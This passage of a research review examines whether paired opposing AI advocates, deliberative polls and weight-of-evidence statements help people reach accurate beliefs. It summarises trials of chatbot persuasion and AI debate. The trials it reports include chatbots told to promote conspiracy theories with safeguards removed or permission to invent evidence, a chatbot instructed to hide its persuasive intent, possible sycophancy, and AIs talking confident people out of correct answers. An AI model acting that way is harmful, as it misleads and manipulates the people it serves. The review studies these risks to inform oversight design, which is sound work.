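Two of the three researchers had earlier run six online experiments with 1,773 people, five about vaccination and one about climate change. A denier's message damaged attitudes most when nobody replied. Some advocates replied with facts, such as a vaccine's safety record. Others exposed the denier's technique, for example by explaining that no medical product can be guaranteed to be 100 percent safe. Each kind of reply reduced the damage by about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, and combining them had no clear added benefit.

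Neither reply backfired, even among American conservatives or people with little confidence in vaccines. The denier swayed these groups more easily, and exposing the denier's technique helped conservatives more than it helped liberals. An opposing AI could likewise expose the technique of demanding certainty, which the tobacco industry relied on, without having to settle every open question the other side lists.

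The rebuttal experiments compared hearing both sides with hearing only the denier, so their results need not conflict with Dixon and Clarke's finding that a balanced article can leave people with more doubt than they would otherwise have had. The same exchange can do harm when it replaces accurate information and help when it replaces unanswered misinformation.

Suppose that users give a true claim an average probability of 0.9 after an accurate answer from a single AI, 0.6 after a misleading one, and 0.8 after a debate. Always showing a debate would then lower belief in the claim by 0.1 when the single AI would have been accurate and raise it by 0.2 when the single AI would have been misleading. On average, debates would raise belief in true claims only if the single AI would mislead users more than a third of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a second advocate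 makes more sense as a defense against a persuasive AI that users have reason to distrust than as a routine addition to reliable answers.

### When the consensus is wrong

Telling people what experts think helps only if the experts are right. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who later won a Nobel Prize, were among the few who argued that bacteria caused them. An accurate weight-of-evidence statement at the time would have pointed readers toward the wrong answer.

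This is a good reason to let dissenters speak, but a weaker reason to give them equal standing when the audience cannot evaluate their case. Marshall and Warren had to persuade other researchers, who could test their claim. Someone who can't run the test has little to go on except how many researchers the evidence has convinced, and how independently those researchers reached their views. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021) quotes Imundo and Rapp making a similar point. They recommend weight-of-evidence statements partly because these allow "fringe voices to be heard," if people consider that important.

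Editors may find it easier to leave dissenters out. In *Climate journalism is broken*, Pielke argues that the campaign against false balance succeeded so well that climate reporting now typically contains no differences of opinion, and that this has created a bias of its own. The count by McAllister and colleagues does not settle whether he is right, because they checked whether articles were accurate about humans causing climate change, not whether journalists covered legitimate disagreements, such as how much warming contributed to a particular heat wave.

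A weight-of-evidence statement can also overstate expert agreement. Koehler's panel of economists was nearly unanimous about carbon taxes but split three ways on the minimum wage. A tool that reported a consensus on both would give people unwarranted confidence about the minimum wage. The statement must therefore address the exact question asked, and sometimes the tool should report that experts are divided or that few have studied the matter.

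### Rules for chatbots

Chatbot developers face the same choice as editors, and they try to avoid both mistakes in their published rules. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, tells them to present significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, calls for balanced information on contested questions but says this does not justify false balance. To follow either rule, a model has to judge whether a question is settled, and it may judge wrongly.

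Such rules are easiest to apply when a chatbot answers in its own voice. A user who asks for paired advocates has requested two one-sided arguments, and an advocate that keeps conceding that most experts disagree with it isn't providing one. The weight-of-evidence statement would have to come from outside the debate, perhaps as a separate message after the closing arguments, with figures on expert agreement where they exist and a link to their source. If one of the debaters wrote it, the user would have good reason to treat it as another argument.

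Developers could check whether this works by adapting Koehler's method. They would show people debates on settled and unsettled questions, with and without the statement, and measure how well people's confidence distinguishes settled questions from unsettled ones. Including settled questions is essential because a model that treats both sides equally will look fair if it is tested only on contested questions, even if it would treat the claim that vaccines cause autism the same way.

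## Deliberative polls and balanced briefing materials

In most of the false-balance experiments, people read or watched arguments from two sides for a few minutes and then answered questions alone. A deliberative poll gives people a balanced briefing, a weekend to discuss it with others, and a chance to question experts. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. Most of these polls are about policy, where giving both sides equal space is not necessarily false balance.

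### How a deliberative poll works

One of the largest American examples, America in One Room, brought registered voters from around the country to Dallas in September 2019. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe how it worked:

1. A survey organization recruited a random sample of voters and asked them to rate 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor).
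2. The organizers prepared a briefing document with the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan committee checked it for accuracy and balance.
3. Participants discussed the proposals in randomly assigned groups of about 13. Moderators tried to make sure that each group covered the arguments on both sides, and gave no hint of their own views.
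4. Each group agreed on questions to put to panels of experts who disagreed with one another.
5. Before going home, participants rated the same proposals again in confidence. The groups never voted or tried to reach a joint decision.

In all, 523 people completed the weekend. A control group of 844 answered the same questions at about the same times, without the briefing or the discussions.

### Where the parties converged

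Fishkin's team classed 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarized, meaning that majorities of the two parties took opposite sides and at least 15 percent of each party chose the most extreme rating on its side. The gap between the parties' average ratings shrank significantly on 18 of the 26, and on one more, rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement, both parties ended up in favor. The gap shrank slightly on four others and grew slightly on three: a Green New Deal, more oil and gas production, and taxing capital gains like wages. The control group barely changed.

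| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
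| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.10 → 7.94 | 3.50 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |
| Expand oil and gas production | 3.90 → 3.21 | 7.00 → 6.47 | 3.07 → 3.26 |

In all six rows, both parties moved in the same direction, and the gap changed because one moved further. This happened on nearly three-quarters of the polarized proposals. It suggests that people responded similarly to the same arguments, as Bayes' rule predicts for listeners who agree on what the evidence means, and didn't just meet in the middle. On refugees, Democrats moved away from the middle, but Republicans moved further in the same direction, so the gap still narrowed. A briefing that leaned to one side could also push both parties the same way, but if there was a lean, it wasn't consistent, because participants moved left on immigration and right on the economy.

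The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 less polarized proposals. Fishkin and his coauthors had expected convergence mainly where the parties started far apart, because they think people usually reach such positions after hearing only one side. Some of the convergence on the most polarized proposals could be regression to the mean, but the control group would have shown that too. The control group also provides a comparison for people who began at 0 or 10 and could only move inward. These people converged on all 26 proposals, significantly more than people in the control group who began at the same extremes.

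The participants also came to dislike the other party less. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' ratings of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' ratings of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. Compared with the control group, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by 10 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. In Levy's Facebook experiment, offering people news from the other side narrowed this gap by only 0.58 points.

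Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* that the participants were better educated and slightly more liberal than the control group from the start. People willing to spend a weekend discussing politics may also be unusually open to persuasion. However, before the event, the two groups gave similar answers about whether people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons for their views.

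### Ten months later

Participants' views had moved most of the way back when Fishkin and colleagues surveyed both groups again in July 2020, and the comparison with the control group no longer showed a clear effect. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), participants' average score on immigration had fallen from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but by July it was back up to 4.01. Their dislike of the other party had also returned. A bitter presidential campaign was under way during those months, so the changes might have lasted longer in a calmer year.

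Shortly before the 2020 election, however, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 percentage points among participants and by 4 points in the control group. The participants' more liberal starting views may explain some of this gap, but a statistical model that accounted for their earlier views and backgrounds still underestimated Biden's support among people near the middle. The researchers argue that the weekend made people more politically engaged. Ten months afterward, participants were following the campaign more closely than the control group, and more of them knew which party controlled each house of Congress. A short session with two AI advocates seems less likely to change people's habits in this way.

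### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has described a "law of group polarization," by which people who discuss an issue with others who share their leaning tend to end up with a more extreme version of that leaning. He says this happens because they mostly hear arguments for the side they already favor, and because they adjust their views to fit in with the group.

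To illustrate the first reason, suppose there are ten good arguments on each side of an issue, and each person knows three for their own side and one for the other, picked at random. If six people on the same side share what they know, each ends up knowing an average of 8.8 arguments for their side and 4.7 against it. Their side's lead has grown from two arguments to about four, although nobody has said anything false. In a group with three people from each side, everyone ends up knowing an average of about 7.5 arguments for each side.

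In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie tested the idea with 63 people in Colorado. Separate groups from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. Their later account, *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), adds that opinions within the groups became more uniform, even when people stated them anonymously.

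Several features of America in One Room could explain why its participants moved in the opposite direction from the Coloradans. Random assignment mixed the parties, and the briefing, moderators and expert panels supplied arguments that a group might have missed. The groups also had no joint decision to make, and *Deliberative Distortions* suggests that making one may change a discussion's effects. Confidential questionnaires can't fully explain the difference, since the Coloradans' anonymous opinions also became more extreme. The mix of people is probably the most important difference, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show this.

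A better test comes from a meeting about the federal budget deficit, held in 19 cities on one day in 2010. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, analyzed surveys from 2,793 people whom the organizers had randomly assigned to 339 tables. Every table had a moderator and the same balanced reading material, but the mix of conservatives and liberals varied by chance. People moved toward the views of the others at their table. Conservatives at very conservative tables did not move disproportionately far, nor did liberals at very liberal tables. The same patterns appeared at a 2007 event on health care in California.

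Esterling and colleagues consider these results inconsistent with Sunstein's law, but they tested a strong version of it, in which like-minded company has an extra effect on people who already lean that way. Even without that extra effect, a conservative at a conservative table would usually end up more conservative than one at a mixed table, despite both having read the balanced materials. If someone reads a balanced AI debate and then discusses it with a chatbot that tends to agree with her, the chatbot could have a similar influence.

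There was slight evidence that liberals became more liberal at the tables with the widest range of views, but this could easily be chance. If the effect is real, it would matter for paired advocates, who are supposed to disagree as much as possible. However, people at a divided table also disagree with one another in person, so the result may not carry over.

### How much the briefing does by itself

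An AI tool can provide balanced reading more easily than a group discussion, so it matters whether the reading or the discussion changes minds. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues built an experiment into a 2002 deliberative poll of 133 people from the New Haven area in Connecticut. Everyone got a briefing on how much service the local airport should offer and whether towns should share tax revenue from new businesses. On Saturday morning, half the groups discussed the airport and the other half discussed revenue sharing. Everyone then repeated the survey before the groups switched topics.

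By that point, people who had discussed revenue sharing had moved 0.313 points toward voluntary or state-encouraged sharing and away from local control, on a scale from −1 to 1. People who had only received the briefing on it had moved by −0.012, or essentially not at all. Once they had discussed it too, they moved by 0.318. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two groups, but J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary of the experiment, confirms which one moved.)

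By contrast, discussing the airport made no significant difference to people's views. Support for expansion fell by 0.168 points among those who had discussed it and by 0.085 among those who had not. Neither group changed much afterward. Farrar and colleagues think people had less to learn about the airport, because the main local newspaper had published 74 articles on airport expansion in the previous year and had mentioned revenue sharing only seven times.

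Discussion may still have made people less sure about the airport. The Yale Daily News reported that 73 percent supported expansion both before and after the weekend, but the share who strongly agreed fell from 49 to 41 percent. Strong agreement is only a rough measure of certainty, though, and the question of whether to expand the airport has no right answer.

In the experiment, sending people a balanced briefing without discussion achieved little on revenue sharing, but many participants may hardly have read it. Between the first survey and the second, correct answers to two factual questions on revenue sharing rose by 40 percentage points among people who had discussed it and by only 6 points among people who had not. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if people read the briefing carefully. It also can't separate the effect of the small groups from that of the expert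 panels, because each session included both.

Fishkin and colleagues cite the New Haven poll as evidence that people who only receive information hardly change their views. Their claim fits the results on revenue sharing better than those on the airport, where most of the change seems to have come before or outside the formal discussion. They also say that information alone is likely to backfire among strong partisans. This second claim relies on early findings, like those of Nyhan and Reifler, that much larger experiments have mostly failed to reproduce.

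In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Goodin and Niemeyer found the opposite pattern in an Australian citizens' jury, a small panel that considered an environmental issue. The jurors' attitudes changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion. This was a single jury, and the information came first, so there may have been less left for the discussion to change. But the jurors had set aside time to absorb the information and think about it, which many people in New Haven apparently had not done. Discussion may therefore help partly because it makes people pay attention. If so, two long AI-written statements would do little for a user who only skims them, and AI advocates that asked her questions might do more.

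### Ten minutes with a chatbot

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared chatbots directly with deliberative polls. The researchers took 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, energy, elections and how chatbots should behave from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, including America in One Room. They asked 4,088 people to rate the proposals on one topic, talk to one of six chatbots from 2025, and rate the proposals again. Three-quarters discussed their assigned topic, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest talked about travel.

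Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after people discussed them with a chatbot. People who chatted with one about travel showed no sign of this, so neither simply chatting with an AI nor answering the questions twice is likely to explain it. The six chatbots had similar effects, although users rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

Hewitt and colleagues find this encouraging because deliberative polls change minds through a process that people of different politics can accept as fair. They don't treat the polls' results as correct answers, and they advise against training chatbots to match them. A chatbot with better information might reasonably move people in the opposite direction from the polls.

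However, the chatbots did not bring people closer together. The spread of opinion (the standard deviation of the ratings) rose by about 0.1 points on the 0-to-10 scale, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. The rise was statistically significant by itself but not when compared with the travel group (p = 0.07), so the conversations may not have caused it. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans did not change detectably with the chatbots (it grew by 0.03 points), whereas it had shrunk by 0.31 in the polls.

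Two interventions can shift average opinion by the same amount while one narrows the spread of opinions and the other widens it. Suppose half of a group rates a proposal 3 and the other half rates it 7. If a deliberative poll's weekend of discussion raises the first half to 4, the average rises from 5 to 5.5 and the gap shrinks from 4 to 3. If a chatbot raises the second half to 8, the average also rises to 5.5, but the gap grows to 5. A developer who checked only the average would think the chatbot had the same effect as the poll.

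Hewitt's team suggested that the chatbots may have been sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear, but did not confirm this. A sycophantic chatbot would be like the group of six people on the same side in the earlier example. The difference could also come from the short conversations or the absence of other people.

Each person in the experiment discussed the issue with a single chatbot that had no assigned side, so the results do not show that opposed AI advocates would polarize people. If sycophancy was the problem, an AI assigned to the other side could help, because it could not simply agree with the user. But the advocate on the user's own side might give her more reasons for her original view than an agreeable chatbot would. Repeating the experiment with an added group that heard paired advocates would show which effect was larger.

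If what was missing was contact with other people, a second AI would probably not provide it. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the warmer feelings in Dallas to contact between members of the two parties, who met as equals and worked together on questions for the experts. Someone could come to respect an AI that argues for the other party's policies and still feel the same about that party's voters.

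The briefing would be easier to copy. In a deliberative poll, people from both sides check the arguments before participants see them, but AI advocates write theirs on the spot. For common topics, developers could ask experts on each side to approve a shared set of facts and arguments for both advocates to use. Where one side has much better support, the set would include a weight-of-evidence statement.

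## Trials of chatbots that argue against a person's belief

The chatbots in *DeliberationBench* discussed policies without defending an assigned side. In most trials of AI persuasion, though, researchers assign the chatbot a position and measure how much people's views change. When the chatbot argues against something a person already believes, the trial comes close to testing one of two opposing AI advocates, the one that is supposed to correct the person.

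The best-known example is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. They asked 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory to describe it and explain why they found it convincing. Each person then had a three-round exchange with a chatbot, which responded to those reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. This surprised many psychologists, who had assumed that evidence has little to do with why people hold such theories.

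### Which parts of the conversation matter

A chatbot is polite, well informed and apparently neutral, and any of these qualities might explain the result. Paired advocates would still be well informed but would no longer appear neutral, so it matters which quality was responsible. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested this by removing one feature at a time. They randomly assigned 1,290 Americans to eight versions of the procedure. Everyone had rated their theory at 50 or higher on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).

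| Version | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Original conversation | 10.9 |
| People knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Researchers presented the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to be brief (about half as many words) | 13.8 |
| People rated their belief before describing their evidence | 10.3 |
| Rated statement left out the person's own evidence | 13.3 |
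| AI told to persuade without facts or reasons | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the original. Without facts, the chatbot still told people the theory was false, but relied on analogies, stories and sympathy for people caught up in the events, such as the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Costello and colleagues cite a similar result from politics. Lin and colleagues (2025) found that AI canvassers in the Canadian and Polish elections were much less persuasive when they could not use factual claims.

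Calling the exchange a debate did not detectably weaken its effect, which is encouraging for paired advocates. But this debate had only one AI, and the person had to defend the theory alone. Most groups also had only about 130 people, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half the original effect. If the debate label had weakened the effect by a quarter, the researchers would probably have missed it.

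A second experiment, with 903 people and a newer model, added a control group that chatted about an unrelated topic. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the original conversation and by 1.4 points in the control group, so regression to the mean explains very little of the drop. A single message tailored to the person's reasons had about 79 percent of the effect of the full conversation. Two AI advocates might therefore achieve much of their effect with one statement each, as long as the statements address what the reader actually believes.

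People were still far from accurate afterward. If every theory in the first experiment was false, the original conversation improved the group's Brier score from about 0.67 to 0.54, more than twice the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering "one half." About one in six of those who began above the midpoint ended below it.

### When people know what the chatbot is trying to do

Users of paired advocates know that each AI is arguing for a side. In the table above, telling people this made little difference. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found that a fuller disclosure halved persuasion. In July 2026, a week before an EU rule began requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI, they had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot was the same for everyone,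 but one group saw no notice, another saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the card. The label probably failed because at least 98 percent of every group already knew they had talked to an AI. People who saw the card reported arguing back more and rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, but they were not noticeably angrier.

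The most likely reason for the different results is that the card disclosed both an intention to persuade and an instruction to hide that intention from the user. Someone who reads this has good reason to distrust the chatbot, whereas the people in the conspiracy experiment learned only that the AI would try to change their minds. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the card as a whole, so they cannot say which part of it mattered. The difference in subject may also have contributed. A fact about the moon landing can contradict a theory no matter who supplies it, but a campaign's case for a policy depends more on which considerations the campaign chooses to mention.

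The two results may also be closer than they look. The card removed about 54 percent of the chatbot's effect, which would have been a loss of 5.9 points in the conspiracy experiment. The estimated loss there was 1.8 points, with a 95 percent range from a loss of 6.1 points to a gain of 2.5. A loss proportionally as large as the card's is therefore unlikely but just within the range.

If disclosure weakens both advocates equally, they can still balance each other, though the user will learn less from each. The danger is greater when only one is open about its aims. Suppose a covertly persuasive chatbot moves someone by 12.6 points, and she then consults an opposing AI that discloses everything and moves her back by 6.3. If the effects add up, she keeps half the original shift.

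### Whether anyone moves the wrong way

Researchers often report that chatbots that argue against a person's belief do not cause backfire. The evidence for this is good for participants' average beliefs, fairly good for the subgroups researchers have examined, and weak for individuals.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which GPT-4 argued against people's views, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on political topics in schools with 1,819. People with no leaning heard one side or the other. Some participants read a single message, and others had a six-turn conversation. They moved about 2.5 to 4 percentage points toward the AI's position, compared with people who read or chatted about board games. Only one version, on immigration, had no clear effect. In that version, the AI asked questions to help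 people persuade themselves and could not introduce new arguments. This result fits the finding that chatbots need facts and reasons to persuade.

Strongly held opinions are a harder test. Hruschka and Appel's *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* reports two experiments with 1,035 Americans, who were asked about Ukraine, the budget deficit, guns and energy. A chatbot then argued against each person's most extreme answer. One chatbot was blunt, and another acknowledged the person's view and asked questions about it. Across the two experiments, both chatbots left people's opinions closer to the middle than a chat about firefighters did, by 0.28 and 0.27 standard deviations. The first experiment alone found no significant difference between the groups.

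The published averages imply that even the control group, who chatted about firefighters, became less extreme by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 5, probably because of regression to the mean. The arguments lowered extremity by about the same amount again, so without a control group their effect would have looked about twice as large. The scale also left little room to record a stronger belief, because the average person started above 4. Someone who became more convinced might have given the same answer as before.

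The blunt chatbot did seem to affect how people felt about their opponents. On a scale from cold to warm, people whose chatbot listened ended up 0.23 standard deviations warmer toward those who disagreed with them than the control group, which chatted about firefighters, and 0.55 warmer than people who talked to the blunt chatbot. This implies that the blunt chatbot left people about 0.3 standard deviations colder than the control group. On another measure, which asked about traits such as selfishness and intelligence, the blunt chatbot's users judged their opponents no more harshly than the control group did. Hruschka and Appel warn that unreceptive chatbots could fuel polarization. An AI advocate could therefore moderate a user's opinion while making her feel colder toward people who disagree with her.

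More moderate opinions did not reliably bring more respect for opponents. Argyle and colleagues found that people became more willing to see their opponents as reasonable only after conversations about schools, in which the AI often argued for tolerance.

The arguments could still backfire in some subgroups without affecting the average. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell even among the people who were most convinced at the start. Compared with the control group, it fell 7.3 points more among people whose friends and family mostly shared the belief, and 9.8 points more among those who considered the theory very important to their view of the world. Pooling this trial with the two from 2024, Costello and colleagues estimated an effect of 10.7 points among people with low trust in AI. Political party made no significant difference.

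*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides the main contrary evidence. The researchers asked 336 Americans whether the government should spend more or less on defense, before and after a conversation with one of three chatbots. All three had the same facts, but one framed them in favor of cuts, one in favor of increases, and one neutrally. On average, people moved in their chatbot's direction. However, one-third of conservatives became more committed to their original positions after talking to the chatbot that favored cuts, as did more than half of liberals after talking to the one that favored increases.

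These shares are evidence of backfire only to the extent that they exceed the share whose views hardened after talking to the neutral chatbot. The groups were also small once divided by chatbot and politics, and the analysis left out 178 of the 514 people recruited, including those who did not finish. Wise and colleagues call the study exploratory. They suggest that people resist opposing values more than opposing facts, which is plausible and worth testing because one of two paired advocates will usually appeal to values the user does not share.

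Individual reactions are the hardest to study. In the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, 1,058 people who had talked to a chatbot that could use facts explained their reactions. Of these, 474 (45 percent) had not lowered their belief, though for most of them it may have stayed the same. In the experiments by Argyle's team, the largest individual shift away from the AI's position was half the scale. A single shift like that could reflect backfire or a misread question.

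Comparing individuals with a control group helps show whether a chatbot made some people more convinced of a false theory, but it cannot settle the question. Suppose belief in the theory rises among 20 percent of the control group and 12 percent of the people who talked to a chatbot. The chatbot may have stopped 8 people in every 100 from becoming more convinced and harmed nobody. It may also have stopped 15 and made 7 others more convinced. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases because they cannot observe what the same person would have believed without the conversation. A higher share in the chatbot group would prove that the conversation backfired for some people, but a lower share does not rule this out. Researchers could learn more by having each person discuss several beliefs, some with an opposing chatbot and some without, and checking whether the same people repeatedly become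 more convinced when the chatbot argues against them.

People's beliefs can also move apart without any backfire. In the original conversation in *Just the Facts*, the standard deviation of belief rose from 15.6 to 24.6 points. Part of the increase was inevitable, since the study admitted only people who rated their belief at 50 or higher. But some believers moved a long way toward the truth while others hardly moved, so they disagreed more than before. A researcher who measured only polarization would count this as harm, although average accuracy improved.

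Tomaino found that people argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI, which may be part of the reason backfire is rare. Neither these trials nor Kalla's eight-week trial gave people their own advocate to supply counterarguments, so they cannot show whether people's beliefs would harden more often if they had one.

### Whether the truth has an advantage

Most of the conspiracy theories in these trials were false, so the chatbot was usually arguing for the correct view. With paired advocates, another AI would defend the theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested each side separately. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories in the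 first three experiments as false.

The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column adds the two effects, as a crude guess at what would happen if the same person heard both sides. A positive total means the person would believe the theory more than before.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | +1.5 |
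| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | −1.0 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | −6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | +6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | −9.2 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | +2.4 |

Neither side had a consistent advantage except when GPT-4o had to be accurate. Some pairs of opposing arguments would roughly cancel out, which would protect people from being misled but leave them as unsure as they were before. In the first experiment, however, the truth more often produced large changes in belief, which the averages don't show. Of the people who heard the case against the theory, 16 percent moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it.

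A second AI could also reverse the first one's effect. In the same experiment, the researchers told people who had heard the case for the theory that the chatbot had misled them, and another AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The second AI had more help than an opposing advocate normally would, because the researchers had told people the first AI was wrong, and the first AI could not reply. The experiments also did not test whether an AI defending a false theory could persuade people after an accurate AI had spoken. If speaking last is an advantage, it could help the false side too.

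Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments reduced the effect of its arguments for the theory by about three-fifths, but did not significantly weaken its arguments against it. The effect fell for two reasons. In about 15 percent of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory as instructed, and often ended up arguing against it once it began listing accurate facts. When it did argue for the theory, it was 64 percent as effective as the standard model. It could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

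When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to promote a theory and gave it permission to invent evidence, it usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. This is good for the user, but a developer who wants an advocate for each side gets only one. The benefit to the user also depends on the model being right about which side is false. Almost all of these theories were false, so the experiments could not show whether the same caution would weaken the case for an unpopular claim that is true.

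People seem to respond to factual claims whether or not they are accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that the most effective way to make a chatbot persuasive on British political issues was to have it use a lot of facts and evidence, and that more persuasive chatbots could also be less accurate. This makes it riskier to rank advocates by how often they change minds.

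Listeners who know something about the subject are harder to mislead. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people questions about subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. An AI then argued for one of the answers. When it disagreed with the person and its track record could not have revealed whether it was right, it persuaded the person 81 percent of the time when it was right and 71 percent when it was wrong.

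This ten-point advantage grew with people's initial confidence, from about 1 point for those who were 50 percent confident in their first answer to 17 points for those who were 90 percent confident. At 90 percent confidence, the AI would persuade an estimated 77 percent of people who were wrong and 60 percent of people who were right, so confidence protected people from persuasion mainly when it was justified. The link with confidence may explain why the truth had no consistent advantage in the conspiracy experiments, where everyone started out unsure.

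Some of the advantage came from AIs conceding. Across the four experiments, they conceded in 8 percent of conversations where they had to defend a wrong answer, but in only one of the 1,467 where they defended the right one. When Jones and colleagues removed the concessions from the pooled data, the overall advantage fell just short of statistical significance, though it still grew with people's confidence. GPT-5, the newest model they tested, never conceded in 702 conversations, so more capable models may concede less often when they are wrong.

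Being confident and right gave people only limited protection against an AI's arguments. In one experiment, the AI's last task was to argue against the correct answer that each student was most confident in. The students' average confidence in these answers was 95 percent, yet 42 percent switched to the wrong answer after a conversation. When the AI named the wrong answer without arguing for it, 17 percent switched. This is the clearest evidence in these trials that a single AI can talk people out of something they know, and a second advocate would help most in this situation.

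In the same experiment, students learned to distrust a bad adviser only if they were shown the right answers. An AI that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 21 percent of the students who had seen the correct answer after each conversation and 48 percent of those who had not. People who ask a chatbot about vaccines or climate change rarely get feedback that quickly. An opposing advocate could point out each mistake immediately, but the user would still have to work out which of the two was wrong.

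## Trials in which two AIs argue before a human judge

Researchers have used questions with known answers to test how well people can tell which of two opposing AIs is wrong. Most of these trials compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is right about half the time. People have usually done better with debate, but researchers have mostly chosen questions that few participants could already answer.

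### Early trials with hidden stories

In the first trials, in 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions, as Carro and colleagues recount. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success by letting the debaters, but not the judge, read the story. When skilled human debaters argued, judges were right 84 percent of the time after debates and 74 percent after consultancies. When GPT-4 argued, the figures were 78 and 80 percent, which is no clear difference. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters. Their human judges were right 88 percent of the time after debates, 78 percent after consultancies and 60 percent with no help. Kenton and colleagues (2024), using AI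 judges, found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

In the trials by Michael's and Khan's teams, judges started with almost no opinion about the story, and debaters could show them quotes that software had checked against the text. Most public arguments have neither feature. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotes, the debater on the wrong side could invent a different story.

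Judges also made avoidable mistakes. Michael's judges had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other, in a quarter of the human debates they got wrong. People using paired advocates at home would probably stop early too.

### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues chose judges who already had strong views. They surveyed 650 Americans about COVID-19 and selected 68, half with mainstream views and half who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as whether infected men often develop more antibodies than women.

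In a debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another argued that it was false. The debate lasted three rounds, and the judge could question either copy. Both could cite web sources, including misinformation that supported the wrong answer, but the judge could not open the sources to check them. A consultancy used a single copy. The researchers collected 448 sessions of each kind, and judges gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after each session.

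| | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Right answers, mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Right answers, skeptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.272 → 0.231 | 0.266 → 0.335 |

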